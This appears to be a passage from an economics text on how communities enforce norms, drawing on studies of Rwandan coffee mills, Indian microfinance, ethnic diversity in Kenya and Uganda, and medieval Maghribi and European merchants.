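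Farmers' temptation to sell elsewhere explains only part of the result. Macchiavello and Morjaria divided the land around each mill into quarters. A rival mill in the farmer's own quarter lowered the index by 0.34 standard deviations, while one in another quarter, where the farmer was less likely to be able to sell, lowered it by 0.22. If the 0.22 reflects the damage to the mill's finances, the farmer's better options account for only about a third of the 0.34 drop. This estimate is rough because some farmers could probably also sell to mills in other quarters.

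The average mill already had about six rivals, and the effect was weaker where there were fewer than four. Macchiavello and Morjaria caution that their results do not support giving one mill a monopoly over local farmers. The study concerns agreements between a mill and individual farmers, who in the model cannot coordinate to punish a mill that defaults, so it is better evidence for the fallback condition than for claims about collective punishment.

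### Village ties after microfinance

Neighbours who lend to each other expect the favour to be returned. In a theoretical paper, Kranton (1996) raised the possibility that markets displace this reciprocal exchange. The displacement could reinforce itself, since someone who can borrow from a bank has less reason to keep lending to his neighbours, who may then turn to the bank as well. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets*, found that even people who were unlikely ever to use the new source of credit lost ties.

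Researchers followed 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, where a microfinance company planned to offer small loans to poor households. The company had entered 43 of them by the end of 2010, when a crisis in the industry stopped its expansion. In 2006 and 2012, the researchers asked villagers whom they visited, borrowed from, advised and prayed with, among other things. By 2012, microfinance had reduced the number of ties between households, as a share of all possible ties, by about 11%.

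The company had chosen which villages to enter first, so other differences between the villages might explain the result. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also studied 104 neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, where another lender had entered a randomly selected half about two years before the rest. In 2012, two years after all of this lending had stopped, the early neighbourhoods still had 22% fewer ties than the later ones. Neither study's overall estimate quite reaches the usual 5% level of significance, but both are in the same direction.

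Banerjee and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which households would borrow if microfinance were available. In villages without microfinance, 48.2% of ties between two unlikely borrowers lasted from 2006 to 2012. In villages with it, the figure was 5.8 percentage points lower. Ties between unlikely borrowers broke at least as often as ties that involved likely borrowers. Only 18.5% of households borrowed, so if the decline had affected only borrowers' ties, almost half of those ties would have had to disappear.

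Banerjee and colleagues propose that people maintain friendships by turning up at places such as the town square or the tea shop. Someone who can get a loan from a company has less need to go, and his absence gives others less reason to go, including those who hoped to borrow from him. Two neighbours who never wanted a microfinance loan then meet less often, and their friendship lapses. This would also explain why people lost ties based on advice as well as those based on money. A tie between two people who don't borrow might instead weaken because a friend they share borrows and drops out, but that would not readily explain why groups of three unlikely borrowers who had all known each other also broke up more often.

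The explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers developed it after seeing the Karnataka results and did not measure how often people went to the tea shop. The Hyderabad data confirm that people who were unlikely to borrow lost ties, but do not show why.

In both places, unlikely borrowers obtained less informal credit after microfinance arrived. In Hyderabad their spending also became more sensitive to changes in income, while likely borrowers saw little change. The study did not measure misconduct or punishment, so it cannot show whether people became less honest. Gossip travels through the same ties as informal loans, though, so an alternative source of credit that only some members use may reduce the chance that news of an offence reaches everyone else.

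### When leaving is a gain

A community can use the threat of expulsion to uphold a bad rule as easily as a good one. The Corsicans who ostracised anyone unwilling to avenge an injury upheld a norm that most people would be glad to see weaken. Members who would lose a lot by leaving are also not necessarily well off, because a community can increase that loss by making life outside worse. Suppose a guild pays a craftsman 60, and he stays because he could earn only 50 elsewhere. If a factory then offers him 96, he gains 36 by leaving, and the guild loses its hold on him.

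Dixit's lectures include a model of private enforcement that leaves people worse off than no enforcement at all. A mafioso guarantees honest trade by punishing anyone who cheats his customers. Suppose each trader earns 100 when both sides are honest and 30 when both cheat. Protection adds 70 to a trader's earnings, but the mafioso can charge up to 100 for it. A trader who refuses to pay cannot go back to earning 30, because everyone else has protection, so he would have to stop trading and earn nothing. The traders would all be better off without the mafioso, but none of them can escape alone. If they could each earn 40 in another town, he could charge no more than 60, even if nobody left.

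The same reasoning applies to the Rwandan farmers. In Macchiavello and Morjaria's model, a mill must pay a farmer more as her alternatives improve, for as long as their agreement lasts. In practice, the extra 1% farmers received per kilogram did not make up for the late payments they lost.

People who leave may also harm those who stay. Banerjee and colleagues argue that any assessment of microcredit must count the losses of people who never borrowed, though they do not conclude that governments should discourage it. But those who stay do not always lose. If enough traders moved to another town to put the mafioso out of business, those who had been paying him 100 for protection would go back to earning 30 instead of nothing.

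## What cultural distance does to shared standards and sanctions

Suppose shopkeepers from a distant port settle in the cloth town. They speak another language, marry among themselves and worship separately, but they buy cloth on the same sixty-day credit as everyone else. Even though the town has barely grown and the newcomers have nowhere better to buy, the wholesalers will find it harder to hold them to the norm.

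### Four ways enforcement weakens

Leeson observes that social distance makes it harder for people to agree on what cheating is and how to punish it. For example, a newcomer who keeps a shop may come from a port where "sixty days" means roughly the end of the season. If he pays a wholesaler on day eighty, he believes he has kept his word, and the other newcomers take his side, but the wholesaler believes he has cheated her.

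News of cheating may also stop at the boundary between groups. In Leeson's model, when someone cheats a member of the other group, the victim's whole group hears about it but the cheat's group does not. A newcomer who defaults on a local wholesaler can therefore still borrow from merchants from the port.

Even when everyone hears about a violation and agrees that it was wrong, social sanctions may not affect a newcomer. A local defaulter might lose wedding invitations, small loans from neighbours and his place in the burial club. The newcomer never had any of these, so the townspeople cannot take them away.

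Punishing an outsider can look like hostility to his group. When wholesalers refuse to supply a local customer who has defaulted, onlookers see a penalty for default, but when the defaulter is a newcomer, other newcomers may see prejudice and take their business elsewhere. A wholesaler who risks losing thirty customers by punishing one may well decide not to.

Disagreement about standards and fear of seeming hostile both lower q, the share of people who act on the news, but they need different remedies. A written due date would settle what "sixty days" means but would not make a refusal look less hostile.

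Groups may also cooperate less because their members want different things. Newcomers who dislike the town's festival will not pay for it, even if enforcement is good. Studies of diversity and cooperation therefore have to separate differences in taste from failures of enforcement.

### School funds in western Kenya

In western Kenya in the 1990s, the government paid teachers' salaries, but parents raised most of the money for desks, books and classrooms. They paid annual fees and gave at *harambees*, public fundraisers where the crowd cheered people as they gave. Schools could suspend children whose parents did not pay but could not expel them permanently, so they also relied on social pressure. Ten of the twelve headmasters interviewed for *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* (Miguel and Gugerty, 2004) regularly read out the names of late payers at school meetings.

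Miguel and Gugerty compared 84 primary schools in two districts where most people were Luhya, Teso or Luo. They measured diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups:

diversity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one group's share of the population. The result is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 0.5 if there are two groups of equal size. Among all the pupils surveyed, it was 0.49.

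A good school may attract pupils from farther away and so become more diverse, which could hide any harm that diversity does. Miguel and Gugerty therefore used the ethnic mix of the surrounding area instead of the school's own. The area's mix dates largely from migrations and wars in the nineteenth century, and people have moved little since. In a separate survey of 507 households, only three had bought or sold land in 1997 or 1998.

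An area of average diversity raised about 20% less per pupil than a homogeneous area. The minutes of its school committee also recorded 31% fewer threats of sanctions against parents who did not pay or take part. Poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain the difference in threats, because the number of other items in the minutes did not vary with diversity.

The shortfall came mainly from harambees, while income from fees did not differ significantly. Since everyone at a harambee can see who gives, a lack of information about who contributed is unlikely to explain the shortfall. A weaker threat of sanctions is a more plausible explanation. The headmaster of one mainly Luhya school said he struggled to raise money from the Luo minority, who felt less committed to the school, although there were no bad feelings between the groups.

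Miguel and Gugerty's model shows how diversity can reduce contributions even when everyone values the school equally. It assumes that people can sanction members of their own group but not of the other, and that each group coordinates on what is best for its members. Suppose, for illustration, that contributing costs a household 0.75, and that every household gains 1.25 times the share of all households that contribute. A group that makes up 70% of the village gains 0.875 per household from its own contributions, so it makes its members contribute. A group that makes up 30% gains only 0.375, so it contributes nothing, even though it could sanction its members. If the split is 55 to 45, neither group gains enough to contribute.

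When researchers asked 2,251 parents why they had chosen a school, 78% named its closeness to home, and fewer than 1% gave a reason that suggested a wish to separate by ethnicity. This counts against an explanation based on tastes, because parents who disliked mixing or wanted different kinds of schools should try to send their children to schools dominated by their own group. However, some parents may have been reluctant to admit that they wanted separation.

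The evidence that weaker sanctions cause lower funding is less direct. Miguel and Gugerty acknowledge that weak support for schooling could reduce both sanctions and funding, and that a committee planning fewer harambees would have less reason to threaten anyone. The minutes rarely show which parents the committee was threatening, so the study cannot test whether minority parents were more likely to avoid paying. The funding estimate also depends partly on how one measures diversity. It is no longer significant when the measure is based on all schools within five kilometres and the comparison is limited to schools in the same administrative division.

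Miguel and Gugerty also examined 667 community wells. An area of average diversity was 6 percentage points less likely than a homogeneous one to have a working well. However, they consider this result less robust, and they had no records of sanctions for wells.

Diversity does not always prevent people from cooperating, even in a very poor country. In *Collective Action in Diverse Sierra Leone Communities*, Glennerster, Miguel and Rothenberg used historical census data to account for people choosing where to live. They found that local diversity in post-war Sierra Leone was not associated with worse public goods.

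### Separating tastes from sanctions in Kampala

A preliminary survey in a poor and ethnically diverse part of Kampala, Uganda, found that diverse neighbourhoods organised less crime prevention. To explain why, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007), in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, recruited 300 randomly selected residents of the area and used games to test several explanations separately.

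| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groups want different public goods | Survey about security, drainage and rubbish collection | No systematic difference between groups |
| People care more about their own group | Anonymous gifts of money | No more to their own group |
| People work better with their own group | A puzzle that two players solve by talking | 48% of same-group pairs succeeded, 38% of mixed pairs; not a significant difference |
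| People can find members of their own group more easily | A search for a stranger | 43% found a target from their own group, 28% one from another group |
| People follow stronger norms towards their own group | Gifts of money when the recipients can see the giver | Selfish players gave more to their own group |

For the search, the researchers gave each of 148 participants a stranger's name, photograph and home parish. Participants who found the stranger within three hours earned 20,000 shillings, more than half the average monthly income, and the reward then shrank every hour. The 15-percentage-point advantage could help a group enforce its norms, because people who are easier to find are easier to punish, but it is significant only at the 10% level.

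In the gift game, each player divided 1,000 shillings between himself and two people whose pictures he could see on a screen. In some rounds the recipients could also see his picture, and in others he was anonymous. The researchers classed about 40% of players as egoists because they always kept a coin for themselves in a related game. When anonymous, egoists gave no more to their own group than to others. When the recipients could see them, they gave members of their own group 23 to 52 shillings more, depending on how the researchers defined a shared group.

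The egoists favoured their own group in only one version, which suggests that they were worried about how people would judge them. If they had simply cared more about their own group, they would have favoured it in both. Nobody could punish them in either version, so Habyarimana and colleagues assume that they brought expectations from everyday life into the game.

The researchers tested this further with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player kept a 1,000-shilling note or put it into a joint project. Without a threat of punishment, players were 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate with someone from their own group. The researchers then added a third player, the enforcer, who could pay 500 shillings to take away another player's earnings for the round. Overall cooperation rose from 56% to 62%, and the advantage of sharing a group disappeared. The researchers had expected the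 threat to work better within groups. The result may mean that a visible enforcer can substitute for a shared norm, although the estimate is imprecise.

Enforcers who were not egoists punished 58% of defectors when all three players belonged to the same group, but only 35% in mixed trios. They could punish as easily in either case, so they must have been less willing to do so in mixed trios. The search, by contrast, showed a difference in ability. Both probably matter outside the laboratory, where people must find an offender before they can punish him.

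In a later test, participants correctly identified the ethnic group of people in photographs only about half the time. The main analysis of the prisoner's dilemma accounts for this by estimating how likely a player was to see a partner as part of his own group. The games also involved strangers and small sums, so they show only how people in one part of Kampala treated each other on first meeting. People may treat each other differently once they are acquainted.

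### Why lower trust is different from weaker enforcement

Many more studies have examined whether people in diverse places trust each other less. Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020), in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust*, combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies. They found a statistically significant negative relationship on average, and accounting for other differences between people and places generally changed it only slightly. The relationship was stronger for trust in neighbours than for other kinds of trust, and when researchers measured diversity over smaller areas. With this many estimates, even a slight average relationship can be statistically significant, so significance alone does not show that diversity is a major cause of distrust.

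Trust is an expectation about how others will behave, whereas enforcement determines what happens to them if they behave badly. Either can change without the other. A wholesaler may distrust newcomers and still sell to them on credit, because she knows they would lose all their suppliers if they defaulted. She may also trust her old customers so much that she stops checking whether they have paid other people.

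Average trust can fall even if nobody's trust in any particular person changes. Suppose a woman rates her trust in members of her own group at 7 out of 10 and in everyone else at 5. If all her neighbours belong to her group, her average trust in them is 7. If 40% come from other groups, it is 6.2. Dinesen and colleagues describe a similar explanation, in which mere exposure to people who seem different lowers trust.

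Other explanations in the review involve enforcement. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so a diverse neighbourhood may contain fewer friendships. With fewer friendships, news spreads less, neighbours find it harder to sanction those who do not contribute, and residents have good reason to trust each other less. The political scientist Robert Putnam argues more broadly that people in diverse places withdraw from social life and distrust even their own group.

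Surveys of trust cannot easily show which explanation is right. Researchers have tried to distinguish the explanations with separate measures of, for example, linguistic diversity and the concentration of groups, but these measures tend to rise and fall together. Most studies also compare places at a single time, so some other difference, such as poverty, could explain the result. There is less evidence from the threats in Kenyan school minutes and the punishments in Kampala, but it bears more directly on enforcement.

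### Adopting local customs as a signal

A newcomer can make himself less of a stranger. Leeson distinguishes traits that people cannot change, such as ethnicity, from those they can, such as language, religion and dress. For the traits that can change, he measures the similarity between two people as

H = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)/n

where each h is how far they share a trait, from 0 to 1, and each w is how much that trait matters. Suppose language has a weight of 1, religion 0.8 and dress 0.2. A newcomer who speaks the local language 60% as well as a native, dresses like the townspeople and follows another religion has a similarity of (0.6 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or 0.27. Becoming fluent would raise it to 0.4.

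Leeson argues that speaking the wholesalers' language signals that a trader is already inclined to be honest, because learning it pays off only through years of trade. Suppose honest trade with the wholesalers is worth 10 per period, while cheating brings in 30 once, after which they all refuse to deal with the cheater. A patient trader who gives each period 0.9 of the weight of the one before values honest trade at 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, so he prefers to be honest. An impatient trader who uses a weight of 0.5 values it at only 20, so he would cheat. If learning the language costs 50, the patient trader will learn it and the impatient one will not. Any cost between 30 and 100 would separate them, and the wholesalers could then safely trade with anyone who speaks their language.

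If the signal costs less than 30, cheats will buy it too. This might happen if wholesalers accepted a local style of dress as proof of good character. Cheats could also profit from a more expensive signal by using it in several places. If five towns share a language but news does not travel between them, a cheat could pay 50 to learn the language and then collect 30 in each town. A high cost also makes an honest newcomer who cannot afford to spend 50 in advance look like a cheat.

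Signalling still depends on reputation within the town. If a newcomer could cheat four wholesalers before word spread, he would collect 120. Trade is worth only 100 to an honest trader, so any signal that kept cheats out would keep honest traders out too. In Leeson's model, a cheat cannot do this, because news spreads throughout the victim's group.

In the model, only impatient people cheat, and they always do. A real trader may be patient but face an unusually large temptation. If he valued honest trade at 100 but could gain 150 by cheating on one shipment, he would cheat. The money he spent on language lessons years ago would not restrain him, because he cannot recover it by staying honest. A signal helps people choose whom to trust, but keeping that person honest when the stakes rise requires something else.

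Adopting local customs may strengthen enforcement even when it reveals nothing about a person's character. A newcomer who learns the language can understand the local standard and hear who has broken it. If he joins the townspeople's church or burial club, he also has something to lose. These effects depend on the townspeople accepting him, though, and they may still treat him as an outsider because of traits he cannot change.

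### Groups that police their own members

Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, show how groups can cooperate without becoming more alike. They point out that different ethnic groups usually live together peacefully, even where the state is weak. In their model, people know how members of their own group have behaved but cannot tell members of the other group apart, so they cannot single out an outsider who has cheated them.

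One way to keep the peace between two groups is for each to hold the whole of the other responsible for any member's offence. If a newcomer cheats a wholesaler, all the wholesalers stop trading with all the newcomers, who respond in kind. Fear of this conflict can deter cheating, but one offence or misunderstanding may start it. The alternative is in-group policing, in which each group punishes its own members for wronging outsiders. The wholesalers keep trading with the other newcomers because they expect those newcomers to punish the cheat. Both arrangements can sustain cooperation, but in-group policing contains disputes more quickly.

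Punishment by the offender's own group also avoids several of the problems in the cloth town. The newcomers know the offender, speak his language and can exclude him from social events that matter to him. Since they belong to his group, punishing him does not look like hostility towards the group. But this works only if they know about the offence and regard cheating an outsider as wrong.

The enforcement condition shows how much that last requirement matters. Suppose a newcomer could gain 30 by cheating a wholesaler, weights the future at 0.9, and would lose 50 if his own group excluded him. If there is a 95% chance that the group finds out and 90% of its members would act, his expected loss is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 50, or about 38.5, so he stays honest. If only half of the members think that cheating outsiders deserves punishment, his expected loss falls to about 21.4 and he cheats, even though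 the group is just as likely to find out.

The Kampala games give some reason for caution about in-group policing, which depends on enforcers punishing members of their own group just as severely when the victim is an outsider. In the games, enforcers were most likely to punish a member of their own group when the victim also belonged to it. However, the mixed trios combined several different situations, so their lower overall rate of punishment does not show how often enforcers punished their own members for wronging an outsider.

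Outsiders can give a group a reason to discipline a member by punishing the whole group for his offence, as medieval towns did with each other's merchants. If the wholesalers threatened to cut off forty newcomers, each of whom would lose 60, the group would stand to lose 2,400 because of one man's gain of 30. But each newcomer would still prefer to let the others punish him. The threat is also useless if the group cannot find or control the offender, and carrying it out then mainly harms people who did nothing wrong.

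The victim must also be able to identify the offender's group. In Kampala, where participants misidentified people's ethnicity about half the time, many complaints might have gone to the wrong group. Formal membership, such as a guild or a licence, would make identification easier, but an offender might never join.

Leeson's solution can undermine in-group policing. As a newcomer learns the language and makes friends in the town, he depends less on other newcomers, and exclusion by them hurts him less. If the townspeople fully accept him, they can punish him themselves. In the meantime, losing his place in either group may not matter enough to him to deter misconduct, especially if each group expects the other to deal with him.

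## Medieval merchants: one network that stayed closed and one system that outgrew itself

Medieval merchants tried two ways of avoiding the difficulties of dealing with strangers. Some worked mainly through members of their own group, while others traded more widely and made each group answer for its members. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and hired few agents from outside their circle. Towns in western Europe held each other's merchants jointly responsible for unpaid debts until many towns turned against the practice in the thirteenth century. The economic historian Avner Greif has written influential accounts of both arrangements, but other historians dispute his account of the Maghribi traders.

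### Why the Maghribis hired each other

A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, who sent pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it. The agent could run off with the pepper, neglect it, or sell it and report a lower price than he had received. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued that Maghribi merchants kept their agents honest by forming a "coalition" whose members shared news by letter and refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. Many of the letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat kept old papers that might mention God.

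A merchant who had lost nothing himself still had a selfish reason to avoid hiring a known cheat. Suppose an agent could gain 60 by stealing a cargo. An agent in good standing would lose future work from many merchants, worth 100 to him, so he stays honest. A known cheat has already lost most of that work and can lose only what his current employer offers, worth perhaps 40. The employer would have to pay him at least 20 more to keep him honest, so it is cheaper to hire someone else. Nobody needs to punish merchants who break the boycott, which avoids the endless chain of punishments that troubled Dixit. However, the boycott works only while each merchant expects the others to join it. If the others were going to forgive the cheat, he would again have 100 to lose and would be as safe to hire as anyone.

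The same calculation discouraged merchants from hiring outsiders. A Muslim agent, however honest, did not expect other Maghribis to employ him, so he too had little to lose by cheating. Greif's reply to his critics, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), finds no evidence that the group ever agreed to exclude outsiders. It cost each merchant more to keep an outsider honest. Only 2% of the agents in Greif's sample were Muslim. Merchants in Genoa relied more on courts and less on shared news. Between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents.

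Religious hostility probably does not explain the difference. Jews and Muslims often cooperated in other business, and a collection of 105 partnership documents includes three industrial partnerships with a Muslim but none that involved a Muslim agent overseas.

Maghribi merchants also preferred agents who were merchants themselves, because if a merchant cheated, other traders could withhold money they owed him. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the records acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21% in Genoa. This preference probably made it harder for anyone without capital to join the network.

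The Maghribis seem to have preserved their norms by staying closed, but they lost trade as a result. They believed that trade with the Christian world was the most profitable, yet they did not employ the Italian Jewish traders who could have handled it. Dixit adds that when military and political changes opened new markets around the Mediterranean, Maghribi merchants had to find other Maghribis there to serve as agents, which became increasingly difficult. The lost trade is hard to measure because the merchants' letters do not record trades that never happened.

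The group could grow through marriage. In Egypt, Maghribis married into local Jewish trading families and then moved more of their business to the Syrian coast, where those families had traded before. This expanded the network without weakening it, but much more slowly than hiring strangers would have. In *Institutions, History, and Development*, Greif cites the coalition as an arrangement that works but has no built-in way to adapt when circumstances change.

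### The dispute over the letters

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They argue that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In their view, some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, but it was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded. They also argue that European merchants combined reputation and law in similar ways.

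Much of the argument concerns a few letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that people were shunning him after someone accused him of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Edwards and Ogilvie say the accusation was made in a "court", so gossip may only have supplemented the law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. He also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. He therefore suffered much of the punishment meant for cheats, possibly without having cheated.

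Another letter, from around 1040, comes from Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia. After a merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money refused to pay him. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the debtors' hostility to a separate matter involving his father's estate, while Greif thinks it was all one dispute. After appealing to a Jewish court several times without success, the accuser threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done, evidently expecting publicity to achieve what the court had not.

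Greif accepts that Maghribis used courts for many purposes, including registering agreements and making misconduct public, but he disputes that courts were the reason agents stayed honest. By his count, the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four legal disputes between Maghribis over agents, all in Jewish courts. In a collection of 745 documents, at most six court papers concern trade disputes of any kind.

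Such low numbers could be misleading for two reasons. First, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that papers from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the synagogue, though Greif answers that many papers in Arabic script did end up there. Second, as Greif acknowledges, a court that deters cheating also hears few cases. He therefore looks for signs of how strong the courts were. In 1085, for example, Yahūda ben Mūsā sought help against a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts since about 1075. Yahūda had no written contract, and he acted only after hearing that the partner was in Fustat. Greif takes the partner's success in eluding Yahūda for years as a sign that the law's reach was limited.

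Goldberg's research, as Greif quotes it, supports him on reputation but raises doubts about his definition of the group. She found that about 5% of merchants' letters mention legal action, while about 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour. She concluded that the merchant community, rather than the legal system, did much of the enforcement, especially with agents. But she thinks the traders' term "our associates" referred to Arab Jewish traders in general, not just Maghribis. Greif says his main argument would still hold for this larger group.

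The letters support the claim that these merchants relied heavily on reputation and seldom hired Muslims. Even the examples that Edwards and Ogilvie collected include at most 10 Muslims among more than 550 partners and agents. But Maghribis wrote at least 80% of the surviving business letters, so dealings between other groups are largely missing from the record. The evidence for a sharp boundary around the Maghribis themselves is weaker.

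### A town that answered for its merchants

European merchants often traded with people they did not know and might never meet again. Until the late thirteenth century, they usually had no state court with authority over both sides. Each town had its own court, which generally favoured the town's leading citizens. Greif argues in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* that these biased courts still enforced debts to foreigners because of what he calls the community responsibility system. If a merchant failed to pay a debt abroad, the creditor's town could seize the goods of anyone from the debtor's town.

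Suppose a merchant from Pisa borrows 100 in Florence, agrees to pay 10 in interest, and goes home without paying. The creditor spends 2 on making a complaint, and each town's court spends 4 on investigating it. The dispute then proceeds as follows:

1. The creditor complains to the court in Florence, which examines the contract and questions witnesses.
2. If the court finds the complaint valid, it seizes the goods of every Pisan in Florence and demands 116 from Pisa. This covers the debt, the interest, the creditor's costs and its own.
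3. The court in Pisa investigates. If it agrees, it pays Florence and fines the debtor 120, which also covers its own costs.
4. Florence compensates the creditor and returns the goods.

The Pisan judges may care nothing for the Florentine creditor, but they do care about other Pisans. In simplified form, they will make the debtor pay if

F + S ≥ D + C

where F is the value to Pisa of future trade with Florence, S is the value of the seized goods, D is the debt with interest, and C is the total cost of the complaint and investigations. If F is 1,000 and S is 200, refusing to pay would cost Pisa 1,200, while settling costs 120. Because the judges favour their own town, they treat the foreigner fairly. The debtor ends up 10 worse off than if he had paid on time, so he has no reason to default in the first place.

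Florence, too, could cheat by accepting the compensation and keeping the goods. It will return the goods if future lending to Pisans is worth more to its own merchants than everything it could seize. Creditors have no incentive to file false complaints either, because filing costs money and they receive nothing unless the court finds the complaint valid.

The system amounted to in-group policing backed by a threat against the whole group. A lender had to know a borrower's name and town. Merchants from the same town made themselves easier to identify by travelling and lodging together and by witnessing each other's contracts. The lender did not need to know anything about the borrower's past or warn other lenders about him. The system even deterred a merchant from cheating on his last voyage before retirement, when he no longer cared about his own reputation, because his town would still be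 trading after he stopped.

The two courts sometimes disagreed. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice claimed that the heirs of a Pisan owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and Florence granted her the right to retaliate. Greif argues that the system needed such conflicts, because Florence could invent claims if Pisa always paid, and Pisa could ignore genuine claims if Florence never retaliated. Retaliation usually lasted for a limited time, and trade then resumed whether or not the claim had been paid in full.

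The practice was widespread. Of the 44 surviving commercial treaties that Florence made before 1300, 33 mention it. By 1256, towns with about 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed them to seize goods in this way. In Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth, a debtor whose default led a foreign town to seize a neighbour's goods had to compensate the neighbour or face expulsion.

Growing trade at first made the system less harsh, because the threat of losing future trade became enough by itself and towns no longer needed to hold goods as security. In its twelfth-century treaties, Florence threatened seizure, but by the early fourteenth century it normally gave foreign merchants a month to leave before seizing anything.

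### How growth and mobility undermined it

Growth also made it harder to tell who belonged to which town. Members of a large town might not know each other, and people who lived just outside a town could pose as townsmen, borrow money and then leave the court's reach. Towns also had reason to disown anyone who defaulted. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, a court held merchants from Leicester liable for the debts of Thomas Coventry. They insisted he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then appeared, admitted he was from Leicester, and sued his accusers for the damage they had caused him.

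Greif finds a sign of this weakening in the Close Rolls, records kept by the English royal chancery. Creditors could pay to register a debt there, which brought it under the common law and let them claim the debtor's property as security. They had little reason to pay for this while collective liability worked well. The rolls contain one registered debt for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271.

This is suggestive, but the numbers are small, and most of the increase took place within two years, which is faster than towns grow. More trade, or cheaper or more convenient registration, could also have produced the rise.

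Debtors could also flee, since a town could fine a member only while it could reach him or his property. A merchant who could make a living elsewhere had less reason to stay and pay. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence signed at least twelve treaties with other Italian cities that allowed each side to detain merchants who had fled from the other to avoid a penalty. The treaties strongly suggest that flight was a real problem, but they do not show what share of debtors fled or whether that share was rising.

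More trade meant more opportunities for disputes. Between 1302 and 1314, Florence granted at least 36 rights to impound goods and suspended impoundment at least 13 times. Other towns retaliated against it at least six times. The disputes involved at least 30 other communities and became more frequent over the period. Greif cautions that there are no figures on whether disputes were less common before 1302. He reports 36 cases for 1280–1298, but that count also includes confiscations and interruptions of trade, so it cannot serve as a baseline.

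Even if disputes did increase, that would not prove that the system was failing. If trade doubled and disputes rose by half, each deal would have been less likely to lead to a dispute. The Florentine figures may also include conflicts that had nothing to do with debt. Greif writes that later retaliation in Italy was mainly about abuses of foreign merchants' property, such as robbery and unfair taxes.

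### Why rich merchants wanted to leave

Collective liability cost rich merchants more than small traders and benefited them less. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a foreign town will seize a merchant's goods over someone else's debt. A small trader with goods worth 100 abroad expects to lose 5 a year, but he may gain 20 because strangers are willing to lend to him. A rich merchant with goods worth 4,000 abroad expects to lose 200. He gains little in return, since lenders already know him and can claim his property if he defaults, so he would be better off without the system.

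Greif's political evidence fits this explanation. Wealthy merchants took control of Florence in the second half of the thirteenth century, and the city then signed a series of treaties to move away from collective liability. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany, Lombardy and Romagna agreed to abolish it. But the rich still wanted protection from robbery and unfair taxes abroad, and towns kept retaliating over these for centuries. If growth alone had made the system unworkable, it should have failed there too. That it survived where it suited the wealthy is better evidence that inequality mattered than any count of disputes.

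Townspeople who did not trade abroad also had reason to object, because they suffered when foreign merchants stayed away but gained nothing directly from the system. Greif expects that larger towns had more such people and so opposed the system earlier. London gained an exemption for its merchants in the 1130s, and Ypres, the largest city in Flanders, gained one in England between 1225 and 1232. These cases are ambiguous evidence for his view, because a large town also had more influence with a king. London kept the right to seize other people's goods, so it may have been using its power to benefit from the system while its own merchants were exempt.

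### Growth or stronger states?

Stronger states could also explain the decline. A king who wanted more control over justice might have abolished collective liability even if it worked well. Comparing three regions helps separate the two explanations.

| Region | Central authority | What happened to collective liability for debts |
|---|---|---|
| England | A strong Crown | The Crown abolished it in 1275 and gradually built a replacement |
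| Northern and central Italy | No ruler to provide impartial courts | Cities agreed to abolish it in 1279, and wealthy merchants turned to large family firms |
| Germany | A disintegrating empire | Attempts to end it began in the thirteenth century, but towns still used it widely in the fifteenth |

Italian and German towns tried to abandon collective liability without a strong state pushing them, so state power cannot be the whole explanation. State power probably had more influence on what happened next. Without effective courts, German merchants kept relying on collective liability and even hired feudal lords to force towns to pay. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433. A state could also take over too early. The king of France came to this conclusion in 1326 and restored collective liability at the Champagne fairs, where royal justice had apparently reduced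 trade.

England's experience suggests that growth had not made collective liability useless by the time the Crown abolished it. According to a statute of 1283, merchants who had lent money had become poorer because no law gave them a quick way to recover it. This resembles the gap that Posner and Rasmusen feared, in which an old norm disappears before its replacement is ready.

The evidence for mobility and inequality is stronger than the evidence for size alone. Treaties mention fugitive debtors directly, and the rich kept the parts of the system that served them. Size matters mainly in Greif's argument about false membership, for which he offers court cases and the judgments of legal historians but no measure of how often it happened. Greif also develops his models by moving back and forth between theory and historical records, so the fit between them is a weaker test than if he had made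 his predictions before seeing the evidence.

### From the town's debt to the debtor's

Merchants under collective liability largely remained subject to the law of their own town wherever they travelled, whereas territorial law made them subject to the courts of the place where they were. The Florentine treaties on fugitives were a step toward territorial law because they let a city detain another city's merchant on its own territory. A creditor could then pursue the debtor himself or his property, and innocent merchants from the debtor's town no longer had to pay.

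In England, the statutes of 1283 and 1285 set up a system of individual liability, in which royal officials administered justice and creditors could claim collateral. The system took a long time to become effective, partly because the Crown had to learn how to control its own officials. Penalties for debtors also developed slowly, and ordinary creditors did not gain the same power as the Crown to have defaulting debtors imprisoned until 1352.

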